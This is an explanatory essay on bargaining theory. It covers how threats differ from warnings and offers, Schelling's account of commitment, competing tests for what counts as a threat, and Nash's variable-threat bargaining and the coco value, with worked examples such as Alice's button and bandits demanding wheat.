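# Threats, best alternatives, and when a rational agent should refuse to give in

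## Best alternatives, threats and commitments

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide something when each is free to refuse. What a party can get depends heavily on what would happen without a deal, so negotiators often talk about that outcome. A union mentions a strike, a buyer mentions another shop, and a kidnapper mentions what could happen to the hostage. The speaker may be describing what they would do anyway, or something they would much rather not do and mention only to win a concession. Economists, philosophers and decision theorists have long argued over how to distinguish the two, and over whether a rational agent should ever give in to a threat.

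Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) studies the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, and sets aside the search for improvements that benefit both. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Schelling shared, ranks this analysis as his earliest major contribution. He developed it further in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980).

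### What happens without a deal

Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced the term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA, in their 1981 manual *Getting to Yes*. Wolters Kluwer's *From theory to practice* quotes their description of it as "the standard against which any proposed agreement should be measured". For example, a homeowner with a firm offer of $300,000 has no reason to accept $290,000 from another buyer. If that buyer could get an equally good house down the road for $320,000, any price between $300,000 and $320,000 is better for both parties than their alternatives. Negotiation scholars call that range the zone of possible agreement. If one party prefers its BATNA to every deal on offer, no such zone exists and the talks should end without a deal.

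Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, describes common mistakes people make about BATNAs. Some say they have "no BATNA" when they have a bad one, because something always follows a refusal, even if it is being fired or jailed. Others assume that a BATNA cannot itself be a negotiated deal, though the best alternative to an agreement with one firm is very often an agreement with another.

Sebenius's most important correction is to the common definition of a BATNA as one's best outside option, independent of the other side. Many negotiators are stuck with each other. His examples include a sole supplier and its only customer, and a longshoremen's union facing the shippers of the American West Coast. The longshoremen could look for other work and the shippers could send cargo through the Panama Canal, but both expect to deal with each other again after the dispute. The value of a refusal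 to the union depends on what the shippers do next. Sebenius therefore proposed asking what the full consequences of saying "no" are for each side, and how one can influence them. For a firm whose finances improve with time while its counterpart slides towards bankruptcy, the best alternative may be to keep negotiating without agreeing.

When one side's alternative to a deal depends on what the other side does, the other side can make that alternative worse, for example with a lawsuit or a gun. The advice to compare an offer with one's BATNA is then incomplete, because the target of a threat doesn't know its BATNA until it knows what the threatener will actually do.

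Game theorists have a more abstract version of the same idea, the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs that the parties get if they do not agree. Some call it the "threat point", a misleading name because it need not involve a threat. Threats do play a role in the mathematician John Nash's model. As Schelling observed, a threatener in that model shifts the disagreement point, expecting this to move the eventual bargain in its favour, rather than insisting on one particular outcome. Theorists disagree about whether a bargaining solution should let threats influence the bargain in this way.

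### Alice, Bob and a cheaper supplier

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example simple enough to calculate with. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and both value money linearly, so losing $2,000 is exactly twice as bad as losing $1,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She demands $1,000 from Bob and says she will press the button if he doesn't pay.

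Suppose a supplier charges a regular buyer $10,000 for an order that costs $8,000 to fill, and a rival offers the same goods for 5% less. The buyer says it will leave unless the supplier matches the $9,500 price. Matching would reduce the supplier's profit on the order from $2,000 to $1,500, while losing the order would eliminate that profit entirely.

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with | Buyer spends | Supplier's profit |
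|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other side gives in | $11,000 | $9,000 | $9,500 | $1,500 |
| It refuses, and the speaker does as announced | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 | $0 |
| It refuses, and the speaker backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |

The two cases look alike to Bob and the supplier. Each is told to pay or end up worse off, and each ranks the three outcomes in the same order. Both cases can also look like a trade. If the starting point is that the button gets pressed, Bob's payment leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off. For this reason, *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats the payoff structure of extortion as equivalent to that of bargaining over gains from trade.

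The speakers' columns show the difference. After a refusal, Alice does better by backing down, because she keeps $10,000 instead of $9,500. The buyer does better by leaving, because staying costs it an extra $500.

### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling based his definition of a threat on that difference. In a threat, one asserts that one will do, in some contingency, what one "would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". The threatener declares an intention to harm the target unless it complies, although doing so would also leave the threatener worse off, and adopts this plan only to change what the target does. Alice's statement meets all of these conditions.

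Schelling suggested calling the buyer's statement a "warning". A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have every incentive to call them. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. A warning is a true report of what the speaker would do anyway in its own interest, and it tends to help both parties because it helps them avoid an outcome neither wants. The supplier would rather hear about the cheaper rival than lose the order without notice, though it may still want to see the rival's quotation, since true information can be as hard to convey as false information.

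The trespasser example makes the distinction between threats and warnings look more stable than it is. Suppose Alice wires her button to a device that will press it unless $1,000 arrives, and then tells Bob. She is truthfully reporting what will happen if he doesn't pay. Schelling wrote that when the commitment comes before the message, the message is "in effect, a 'warning'". Any definition that considers only the threatener's incentives at the moment of speaking will wrongly classify Alice's message as a warning, and much of the dispute over what counts as a threat starts from cases like this.

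Slantchev's (2014) university lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, define a threat as a pledge to punish an opponent for acting against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to reward an opponent for complying with them. Slantchev added that a promise is costly when it succeeds, while a threat is costly when it fails. This partly explains the appeal of threats, since Alice never spends her $500 if Bob pays.

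Most threats must come with a promise not to carry them out if the target complies. Bob has no reason to pay $1,000 if he expects Alice to press the button anyway. In Schelling's example, the threat of relentless pursuit will not bring a spy out of hiding unless the pursuer also promises immunity to those who come forward. Alice's promise is easy to believe, because pressing the button after Bob has paid would only lose her money. It is harder for her to make a believable promise that she won't demand another $1,000 next week.

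Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had taken roughly the opposite view. In Schelling's example, a man at breakfast threatens to blow his brains out over his neighbour's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If the neighbour knows that the man has arranged to have no choice, he hands over the toast, just as he would to avoid a plateful of scrambled egg on the suit. On this view, Alice's demand would have the same force if pressing the button cost her $9,000, provided that Bob was certain she would press it. Schelling did give some weight to who would be hurt more once people make mistakes, since a threatener who may have to carry out a threat by accident will care how much it would hurt him.

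### Credibility and commitment

The outcome in the toast example depends on what the neighbour believes. A threat or promise is credible to the extent that the other party expects the speaker to go through with it. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are persuasive as they stand, some take work to make persuasive, and some will look like bluffs whatever one does. The buyer's announcement is persuasive as it stands, given the quotation, but Alice's is not, because once Bob has refused, she won't get the $1,000 and pressing the button would only waste $500. Schelling wrote in his first article on the subject that the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threat before the event or after it.

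She does have an incentive to bind herself beforehand. A commitment is anything that ties a party in advance to an action it would not want to take when the time comes. Schelling gave an example of a buyer who gets a better price by limiting his own options. A man wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. The man makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. Buying it for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or keep the house.

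Alice can do the same. She could sign a contract to forfeit $600 if Bob refuses and she fails to press the button. Backing down would then leave her with $9,400 and pressing with $9,500, so she would press. Any forfeit above $500 is enough. She could instead stake her reputation on following through, or hand the button to an agent whose pay depends on pressing it. Schelling also counted manoeuvres that remove the choice altogether, such as driving too fast to stop, so that only the other driver can give way.

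These devices can fail. Bob has to know about the commitment and believe it, or Alice has taken on a liability for nothing. Bob might also pay the third party a modest sum to release her from the contract. And if Bob refuses anyway, Alice is still committed to a threat that no longer serves its purpose. Both would then like to undo the commitment, but they may not agree on how.

Targets can bind themselves as well. Schelling described police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase. An officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver is protected from the driver's threats, because he can no longer do what the driver would demand. A secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, because nobody can check whether a frightened voter obeyed. Schelling insisted that a target should show obstinacy before the threatener commits itself, because it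 does no good afterwards.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Suppose first that Bob chooses act by act, taking the situation as he finds it. Alice has made her demand, and he believes that she will press the button with probability *p* if he refuses. Refusing costs him $10,000 × *p* on average and paying costs him $1,000, so he should pay whenever *p* is above one in ten. If Alice has committed herself and is certain to press, paying saves him $9,000.

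Bob might instead ask which policy to have, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation he could face. Suppose his policy is never to pay, and Alice knows it. She then has no reason to threaten him, because she would lose $500 if she carried out the threat and gain nothing if she backed down. Bob keeps his $10,000, which leaves him $1,000 better off than a policy of paying would, even though refusing a threat Alice had already committed to would leave him $9,000 worse off than paying.

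Much of the philosophical disagreement is about how a rational agent should decide whether to give in when it has made no binding commitment. According to causal decision theory, the agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, given its current situation. According to logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes functional and updateless decision theory, the agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he gives in to a sufficiently credible threat. If he follows LDT, he also considers how his disposition to give in or refuse affects whether Alice, predicting it, would have threatened him at all.

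A causal Bob need not always pay. If other people are watching, giving in to Alice may invite further demands, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that paying can then cost him much more than the sum demanded. He can also bind himself in advance to refuse, like the officer with the numbered tickets. The two theories recommend different choices when Bob has not bound himself, no one else will hear of the matter, and Alice can still predict him well. Even then, the policy argument assumes that Alice will give up if she predicts he will refuse, but she might commit herself to pressing the button whatever she predicts.

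The same policy would hurt the supplier. If it never matches a lower price and every buyer knows this, a buyer with a cheaper quotation still leaves, because leaving saves $500 regardless of the supplier's reputation. The supplier then earns nothing on an order that could have earned it $1,500. Refusing as a rule helps only against people who would not go ahead without hope of a concession, so anyone following the rule has to be able to distinguish people like Alice from buyers who have a cheaper quotation.

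## How to tell a threat from a bargain

Game theorists, philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several tests for telling a threat from a bargain. All the tests classify Alice's demand as a threat, but they give different results for haggling, rent increases, taxes and noisy neighbours. They differ partly because they serve different purposes. Decision theorists want to know when refusing is worthwhile. Philosophers who write about coercion more often want to know when pressure invalidates a person's consent or excuses what he did, as Kiener explains in *Coercion* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

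### What it would cost to carry out

Game theory textbooks such as Philip Straffin's *Game Theory and Strategy* turn Schelling's definition into a test of payoffs, under which an announced act is a threat if and only if it would leave both sides worse off. By this test, Alice can't threaten Bob with an act that would harm him and benefit her, but she can promise not to do it in return for something.

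This cost test has trouble with people who arrange their own incentives, as Alice does when she wires her button to a device. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay "Coercion" shaped most later work on the subject, looked at the speaker's reasons as well. *Coercion* (2026), a university course handout on the essay, goes through four versions of a case in which an employer says that the firm will close if its workers vote for a union:

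- The employer would rather stay open, but commits to closing in order to deter the vote. This is a threat.
- The employer doesn't care either way, and makes the announcement to deter the vote. This is also a threat.
- The employer would really prefer to close if the union won, and says so in the hope of deterring the vote. The handout marks this version as disputed.
- The employer would prefer to close and only wants the workers to know. This is a warning.

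A strict cost test doesn't count the indifferent employer's statement as a threat, because he would lose nothing by closing. The handout compares the disputed version to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. She hopes to make him work, but she didn't decide to fail him in order to discourage laziness, and he would fail anyway. On Nozick's view she is warning him, since only her announcement is meant to deter. By the same reasoning, Alice's device counts as a threat, because she wired the button to make refusal worse for Bob.

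The cost test also classifies many ordinary bargaining statements as threats. Suppose a seller would accept any price above $10 for a widget, a buyer would pay any price below $20, and neither has anyone else to deal with. If the seller says she won't take less than $15, she is saying she would refuse $14, even though refusing would hurt them both. Her statement is therefore a threat, and so is the buyer's "I won't pay more than $13." Even "I never give in to threats" is a threat by this test, since it commits the speaker to refusing even when that hurts them, in order to change what other people do.

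### If the target could not respond

Another test is whether the target would be better off if the speaker knew that the target would never respond to the demand. Bob would be better off, so Alice is making a threat. The supplier would be worse off, so the buyer with the cheaper quote is not making one.

Suppose a neighbour plays loud music and wants $10 to turn it down. If he plays it because he loves it loud, he would do so even if the listener never paid, and the chance to buy some quiet can only help the listener. If he plays it to collect the $10, he would have no reason to bother someone who never paid. In both cases the listener must choose between putting up with the noise and paying $10 for silence, so the listener's payoffs alone don't show which case it is.

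One way to tell a threat from a bargain is to ask whether the person receiving the demand would be better off deaf. If a robber would otherwise find it safest to shoot his victim and take the wallet, the victim gains from hearing the demand. If the robber fears that the neighbours would hear the shot, he might leave a deaf man alone, so the victim could be better off deaf. The character of the person making the demand also matters. Suppose a stranger offers to pull a drowning child out of a pond if a bystander pays him $1,000. If the stranger would have saved the child for nothing had he thought the bystander would never pay, he is extorting money. If he would have walked on, he is selling a service, even if we think badly of him for it.

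This responsiveness test suits decision theorists because it picks out the demands that known refusers wouldn't receive, but that also makes it close to circular. A target that can already work out how it would fare as a known refuser has most of what it needs to decide whether to refuse, and it learns little more by calling the demand a threat. Some decision theorists suspect that "threat" is only a name for the demands that a person has already decided to reject on other grounds. It is also unclear what a target that ignores incentives would do instead, and the test's result can depend on this. For example, a widget buyer who could never pay more than $12 would get a good price, while one who could never buy at all would get nothing.

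Under the responsiveness test, self-defense can also count as extortion. Suppose a woman would kick and scream if someone grabbed her purse, and thieves know it. A thief would be better off if she knew that nothing would stop him, because she might then give up without a struggle, so her readiness to fight counts as extortion. A small child who throws a tantrum in every shop until his parents buy him a toy is using much the same method. The obvious difference is that the woman owns the purse and the child doesn't own the toy, but the test doesn't take ownership into account.

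### Worse off than what?

Nozick separated threats from offers by comparing what the speaker proposes with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat would leave the target worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls such accounts "coercee-focused", because they explain coercion by the change in the target's situation.

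Scott Anderson's entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how to make the comparison. Every conditional proposal has two possible outcomes, and the test is whether the one the target likes less is worse than what would normally happen. For a robber's victim, that outcome is keeping her valuables and getting hurt. People who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. For a travel agent's customer, it is paying nothing and getting no holiday, which is how most days go anyway, so the travel agent is making an offer.

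Nozick saw that "normal" could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him now. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick resolved this by using whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

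In another of Nozick's examples, a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says that from now on the addict must also beat someone up. Nozick compared this proposal with what usually happens, although morality presumably requires the supplier to sell no drugs at all. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes this as a shift between frameworks. Nozick's rule gives both verdicts, since the addict would rather have his usual dose than none, but it makes what counts as a threat depend on the target's wishes. The philosopher Michael Gorr argued that if those wishes matter when the two baselines differ, they should always matter. Anderson objects that customers would like free electricity, so a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills would then be threatening them.

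The usual course of events is also a problematic baseline when prices change. A shop that raises the price of bread leaves its regular customers worse off than they had come to expect, yet it seems only to be making them a poorer offer. Another handout from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), explains that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt therefore proposed a different baseline, namely what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. This separates an insurer, who sells cover against fires that would happen anyway, from a protection racket, which starts the fires itself. Frankfurt made an exception for a proposer who has the target in his power and asks an improper price for something the target badly needs, and he counted the drug supplier as making a threat on that ground.

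Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* is the most prominent defence of a moral baseline. He argues that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, often because the speaker proposes to violate their rights. It coerces only if the target also has no reasonable choice but to give in. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), the course's handout on Wertheimer, applies his ideas to a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual course of events, since the swimmer would drown without a rescuer, but it is a threat if the baseline is moral and the man has a duty to rescue him for free. Wertheimer thought that different purposes call for different baselines. His approach is more useful to a court than to the swimmer, who may well have a right to a free rescue but should still pay if the man would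 otherwise let him drown.

### The search for a neutral default

One way to combine these ideas is to describe extortion as a short game. The threatener can leave things as they are, which is the default, or make a demand. The target then gives in or resists. If it resists, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down. In extortion, the threatener does best if the target gives in, but giving in leaves the target worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default, and leaves the threatener worse off than backing down would.

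Alice's demand fits this description if the default is that she and Bob both keep their money. The widget seller's demand doesn't, because if she walks away, the buyer keeps his money and has no widget, which is where he started. Negotiators in ordinary trade often say they will walk away, but their demands count as bargaining under this model because a failed deal only returns the parties to the default.

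The model depends on the parties agreeing about the default, and they often don't. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles with its allies, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Each side could therefore see the other as having departed from the default. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, one could even argue that the default was nuclear war, in which case hardly any demand would have counted as extortion.

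Suppose instead that one person has all the water, another has all the food, and both will die if they don't trade. The payoffs don't determine which outcome to treat as the default. If the default is death, the owner of the water can demand nearly everything the other person has and still be offering an improvement. But neither of them would ever let the talks fail completely, so it is odd to measure their demands against that outcome. The default could instead be a trade just large enough to keep both alive, in which case demanding more by threatening not to trade at all would be extortion.

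Negotiators have a strong incentive to disguise threats as bargains. For example, a general might say that he personally accepts the terms but may be unable to control his troops when they arrive. He presents a massacre as the default outcome and himself as the person who could help prevent it, without openly threatening anyone.

Blackmail raises a similar puzzle. A photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back to the couple for a large sum. This looks like extortion, but the couple may just have been in the background of a picture of someone else, in which case he could say he is charging a fee to suppress a picture he already had. Perhaps he spends his afternoons near hotels where couples tend to meet, hoping for extra income. Or he may have no such plan, but photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and leave the trade, so only the ones near the hotels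 remain.

The responsiveness test works better here than looking for the default. If couples never paid, the photographer who hunts for them would stop, so his demand counts as a threat. The accidental photographer would have the picture anyway, so the test is whether he would publish it if the couple didn't pay. He might, because a newspaper could give him a good price. Hardin, in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, a 1993 law review article, noted that refusing the mafia leaves both sides worse off, while refusing some kinds of blackmail doesn't. The photographers who survive near the hotels are harder to classify. None of them is there to extort money, but there would be fewer of them if couples never paid.

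### Asking for more than a fair share

Some decision theorists who favour refusing threats define a threat more narrowly. They count a demand as a threat only if the speaker wants more than it would get if both sides coordinated fairly. Their usual example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who says "I will reject anything under $5" is announcing an act that would cost it money, and so is one who says "I will reject anything under $9". Only the second is making a threat under this definition, because the first would accept an equal split.

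This gives plausible answers whenever the parties agree on what is fair. An equal split is easy to defend if both did the same work to get the $10. If the proposer put in $1 of his own, it might be fairer to return it and split the other $9, which gives the responder $4.50. Her fixed demand for $5 would then be a threat, though a very small one. Two people with slightly different ideas of fairness could each sincerely accuse the other of making threats, and both could end up with nothing. Because a sharp cutoff lets such a small disagreement prevent a deal, some proposed strategies have the responder accept an unfair offer with some probability instead of always rejecting it.

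### The same cases under every test

The table applies the tests to seven demands. The widget seller asks for $18. The landlord has charged $1,000 a month for years, has found someone who will pay $1,200, and tells the tenant to match that or leave. The bandits want half of a village's wheat and would profit from killing the farmers and taking all of it. The "usual" column compares each demand with what normally happens, and the "moral" column compares it with what ought to happen.

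| Demand | Cost test | Responsiveness test | Usual baseline | Moral baseline | Fair-share test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widget seller wants $18 | Threat | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat |
| Responder wants $5 of $10 | Threat | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| Neighbour plays for pleasure, wants $10 to stop | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Depends on the right to quiet | Not a threat if the price is fair |
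| Neighbour plays in order to be paid | Threat | Threat | Depends on how long he has done it | Depends on the right to quiet | Threat |
| Landlord wants $1,200 or will relet | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat | Depends on the right to stay | Not a threat |
| State jails people who don't pay tax | Threat | Threat | Unclear | Not a threat if the tax is just | Not a threat if the tax is fair |
| Bandits would profit from killing | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat unless raids are routine | Threat | Depends on the starting point |

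The cost test and the responsiveness test agree in every row. Someone who would lose by carrying out an act has no reason to do it to a target that can't respond, while someone who would gain has the same reason to do it whether or not the target can respond. The tests are also useful for deciding whether to refuse the neighbours and the landlord. A policy of always refusing would stop the neighbour who plays for money, but it wouldn't stop the one who loves music, and it would get the tenant evicted.

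The baselines do worse with the same three cases. If the neighbour has played every night for a year in order to be paid to stop, noise is now the usual course of events, and his demand counts as an offer, just as the slave owner's does. The moral baseline treats the two neighbours alike unless the right to quiet depends on why someone is making noise. Gorr would count even the music lover's proposal as coercive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, his account covers anyone who offers to give up, for a fee, a habit the other person strongly dislikes.

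By contrast, the fair-share test works better than the cost test for haggling and the ultimatum game. If a buyer and a seller both refused every demand that the cost test classifies as a threat, they could never agree on a price, although any price between $10 and $20 would benefit them both. The buyer needs to resist a price of $18 without refusing to trade. The fair-share test allows that, provided that both sides accept a price of about $15 as fair.

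The tests disagree most about taxes and criminal punishment. Crucifying people for not paying their taxes uses up a ruler's resources and benefits him only if others pay out of fear, so his policy is a threat by both the cost test and the responsiveness test. A prison sentence for a murderer differs in that it keeps him away from other people even if it deters nobody. A just punishment is not a threat by Wertheimer's moral baseline, because the offender has no right to escape it. Anderson regards such cases as a difficulty for moral accounts of coercion, because those accounts make it hard to explain how coercion could ever be justified. Kiener gives the example of a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Philosophers who define coercion without moral terms say that the officer coerces the gunman just as a robber coerces his victim, but that the officer is right to do so.

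Taxes are an awkward case for someone deciding whether to refuse all threats. A population known never to respond to punishment would escape being punished for not paying taxes, but it would also lose whatever the taxes paid for. Anderson notes that people may even want the criminal law to apply to themselves, because others can then trust them more easily. Hardin's example of plea bargaining shows that the structure of a demand does little to settle whether it is a threat or a bargain. A prosecutor offers to reduce a charge if the accused accepts a lesser penalty. This is ordinary procedure where the law allows such deals, but it might count as blackmail where the law forbids them. Hardin concluded that one can't derive right and wrong from the facts of a case without adding a moral premise.

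### Bandits who may be bluffing

The bandits are the hardest case for anyone who wants to refuse threats and still respond to warnings. Killing the farmers is their BATNA, so by the cost test they are only describing what they would do anyway. If the farmers refused on principle, the bandits would kill them. The fair-share test gives no firm answer because the result depends on the baseline. The bandits deserve nothing if we start from the farmers' ownership of the wheat, but if we start from what each side could get without a deal, half the wheat might be a modest amount to give up in exchange for everyone's life.

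Exempting such demands from the rule creates an incentive to lie. If farmers give in only to bandits who would gain by killing them, every band will claim to be of that kind. Suppose the village has 100 sacks of wheat and a band demands 50. A strong band would lose the equivalent of 80 sacks in a fight, so it would gain 20 by killing everyone and taking all the wheat. A weak band would lose 120 in the fight, so it would rather leave if the farmers refuse. If the farmers value their lives at 1,000 sacks, they lose 1,100 by refusing a strong band and 50 by giving in. They should therefore give in whenever more than one band in 22 is strong, which lets weak bands take 50 sacks by bluffing even when they outnumber strong ones by almost 21 to one.

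The village could instead refuse everyone, which would keep the weak bands away, but it would lose 1,100 sacks whenever a strong one came. It could ask for evidence, as the supplier might ask to see the rival's quotation, but the most convincing evidence that a band is willing to kill is that it has already killed someone. It could also offer less. A strong band gains only 20 sacks from a fight, so it should accept 25. Weak bands would then gain half as much from bluffing, but they would still have a reason to do it. To apply the rule "Don't give in to threats", the village now has to judge how strong a stranger is, under pressure and with a heavy penalty for getting it wrong.

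A weak band's threat can also become a warning if the band grows stronger. If better weapons brought the cost of a fight below 100 sacks, a band that used to bluff would be telling the truth. Agents that made themselves want to punish refusals would raise the same problem. To handle this with the responsiveness test, we have to look further back and ask whether the band would have armed itself if villages never paid.

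Hardin's history of the word "blackmail" gives a real example of the problem. The word once meant the tribute, often in cattle or labour, that English people living along the Scottish border gave to Scottish chieftains in return for safety from raids. A chieftain was selling a service if he protected them from other raiders, but it was extortion if he only refrained from raiding them himself. A farmer may not have known which he was paying for.

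## Bargaining theories that count threats, and theories that leave them out

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) sets out a theory of bargaining that needs none of these tests. Its only inputs are what each side could do to the other and what that would cost, so Alice's button counts as the same sort of asset as the buyer's cheaper quotation. On this theory, Bob should pay Alice $4,750 even though she never presses the button. Some economists accept that as a correct measure of her bargaining strength. Critics see it as a reward for being dangerous, and a few have tried to build a theory without that reward.

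### The case for counting the power to harm

Part of the case for counting threats is that real bargaining involves them. Schelling counted wage talks, tariff negotiations and out-of-court settlements as bargaining, along with the threat of massive retaliation and taking the right of way from a taxi. In all of them the result depends on what each side could do to the other. The economist Daniel Ellsberg took the same approach in his 1959 lecture "The Theory and Practice of Blackmail". He argued that a target gives in when the chance of punishment is above a threshold he called the critical risk. Bob's critical risk, calculated earlier, is one in ten whether or not Alice has any right to his money.

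A theory that leaves threats out also needs a way to recognize them. A strike costs the workers their wages and the employer its profits, so the cost test would count many strikes as threats. Few economists want a theory of wage bargaining without strikes. The other tests depend on a default or a moral baseline, and the parties often disagree about both. Nash's approach avoids this dispute because it uses only the actions open to each side and the resulting payoffs.

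Someone who can make a threat may not accept a settlement that ignores it. Suppose an arbitrator disregards Alice's button and awards her nothing. If she can bind herself to press it, she may prefer to skip the arbitration and deal with Bob directly. Counting the button gives her a reason to take part, and the settlement wastes nothing because it only transfers money.

### Nash's threat game

Nash's original 1950 bargaining theory takes the disagreement point as given and selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over that point. If the parties can pay each other and both value money linearly, this means choosing the plan with the largest joint total and splitting the gain equally.

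The 1953 theory lets the parties influence the disagreement point. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later described the original case as bargaining with fixed threats and the newer one as bargaining with variable threats. The variable-threat game has four steps:

1. Each side chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no agreement, and is bound by it.
2. The two sides tell each other their threats.
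3. Each names a demand, the least it will accept.
4. If some agreement meets both demands, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

Nash recognized that a threatener would usually not want to carry out the threat for its own sake, so he assumed that something forces both sides to keep their word. Whether a real threatener could arrange this, or would be rational to go through with it, is a separate question. Another difficulty is that the demand stage has many equilibria. Any two demands that exactly use up the available total can be in equilibrium, as long as both sides prefer them to the threats. Nash (1950), an earlier RAND paper with the same title, had described two ways to reach a single answer, one from axioms and one from a model of the negotiation. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*,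 developed a suggestion for choosing among the equilibria that Nash had made but not pursued. They then applied similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

With transferable money, the choice of threats becomes simple. Let *T* be the largest joint total, and let *a* and *b* be what Alice and Bob would have if both carried out their threats. Alice gets *a* plus half the gain from agreeing:

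*a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2 = *T*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

Alice can't change *T*, so she chooses the threat that makes *a* − *b* as large as possible, while Bob tries to make it as small as possible. In effect, they are playing a zero-sum game over this difference, since whatever one side gains the other loses. Alice ends up with half the largest joint total plus half the value of that game to her, and Bob gets the rest.

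Bob has no threat of his own. If Alice leaves the button alone, both have $10,000, so the difference between their payoffs is zero. If she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing, so the difference is $9,500. She therefore threatens to press it, and the threat point is (9,500, 0). The largest joint total is $20,000, which they get by leaving the button alone. Alice receives half the total plus half the difference, or $10,000 + $4,750 = $14,750, and Bob keeps $5,250. If they had started from their BATNAs, the disagreement point would have been (10,000, 10,000), they would have had nothing to gain from a deal, and Bob would have paid nothing.

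The $4,750 is half the difference between the $10,000 of harm and the $500 cost of pressing. By Nash's theory, Alice's original demand for $1,000 was far too low. If pressing cost $9,000, she would get only $500, and if it cost more than $10,000, the threat would be useless to her. Schelling thought her demand could work just as well at a cost of $9,000, as long as Bob was certain she would press. His threatener commits to one demand, and Bob must either accept it or suffer the harm, whereas in Nash's game Alice commits only to what she will do if the talks fail, so Bob can still hold out for a share of what both would save by agreeing.

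### The same answer from other directions

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, define the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They split each player's payoff into two parts, the average of both players' payoffs and half the difference between them. Both players want a higher average, but they have opposite interests in the difference. Cooperation gives each player the largest possible average, and the value of the zero-sum game over half the difference determines how much the weaker player then transfers to the stronger.

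The main example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between the airport, where customers want 40 hot dogs a day, and the beach, where customers want 100. If both sellers choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2.

| | Second seller at the airport | Second seller at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First seller at the airport | $20, $40 | $40, $200 |
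| First seller at the beach | $100, $80 | $50, $100 |

Under the best joint plan, the first seller goes to the airport and the second goes to the beach, for a total of $240. In the game over the difference, both go to the beach, where the second seller is $50 ahead. The first seller therefore gets $120 − $25 = $95 and the second gets $145, so the second pays the first $55.

Neither seller in this example is making a threat in Schelling's sense. If the talks failed, each would do best at the beach whatever the other did, so the threat point is the same as their BATNA payoffs. The coco formula gives a reasonable price for cooperation here and an extortion payment in Alice's case, because it doesn't distinguish a fallback that a player would really choose from one adopted only to hurt the other.

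Nash was not alone in arriving at this answer. Kalai and Kalai show that solutions by Howard Raiffa, by Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal, and by Selten all agree with it when there are two players, full information and transferable money. They also prove that it is the only solution that satisfies a short list of conditions. With full information there are five:

- The players reach the largest joint total.
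- Adding a fixed sum to a player's payoffs adds the same sum to what that player gets.
- Losing an available action never helps a player.
- A player who comes out ahead under every combination of actions also gets at least as much from the solution.
- Removing an action that only duplicates others changes nothing.

A sixth condition, for games with private information, is that a player never benefits from knowing less. Each condition looks harmless, and Kalai and Kalai present them as principles of efficiency, fairness and stability that an arbitrator could adopt. Anyone who thinks Bob should pay nothing has to reject at least one of them.

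### A reason to build more buttons

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, who works on decision theory and bargaining, rejects the third. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor points out that the coco value encourages everyone to invent worse ways of hurting each other, just to improve their bargaining position. A new weapon that costs nothing to use, and that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, is worth $500 to its owner.

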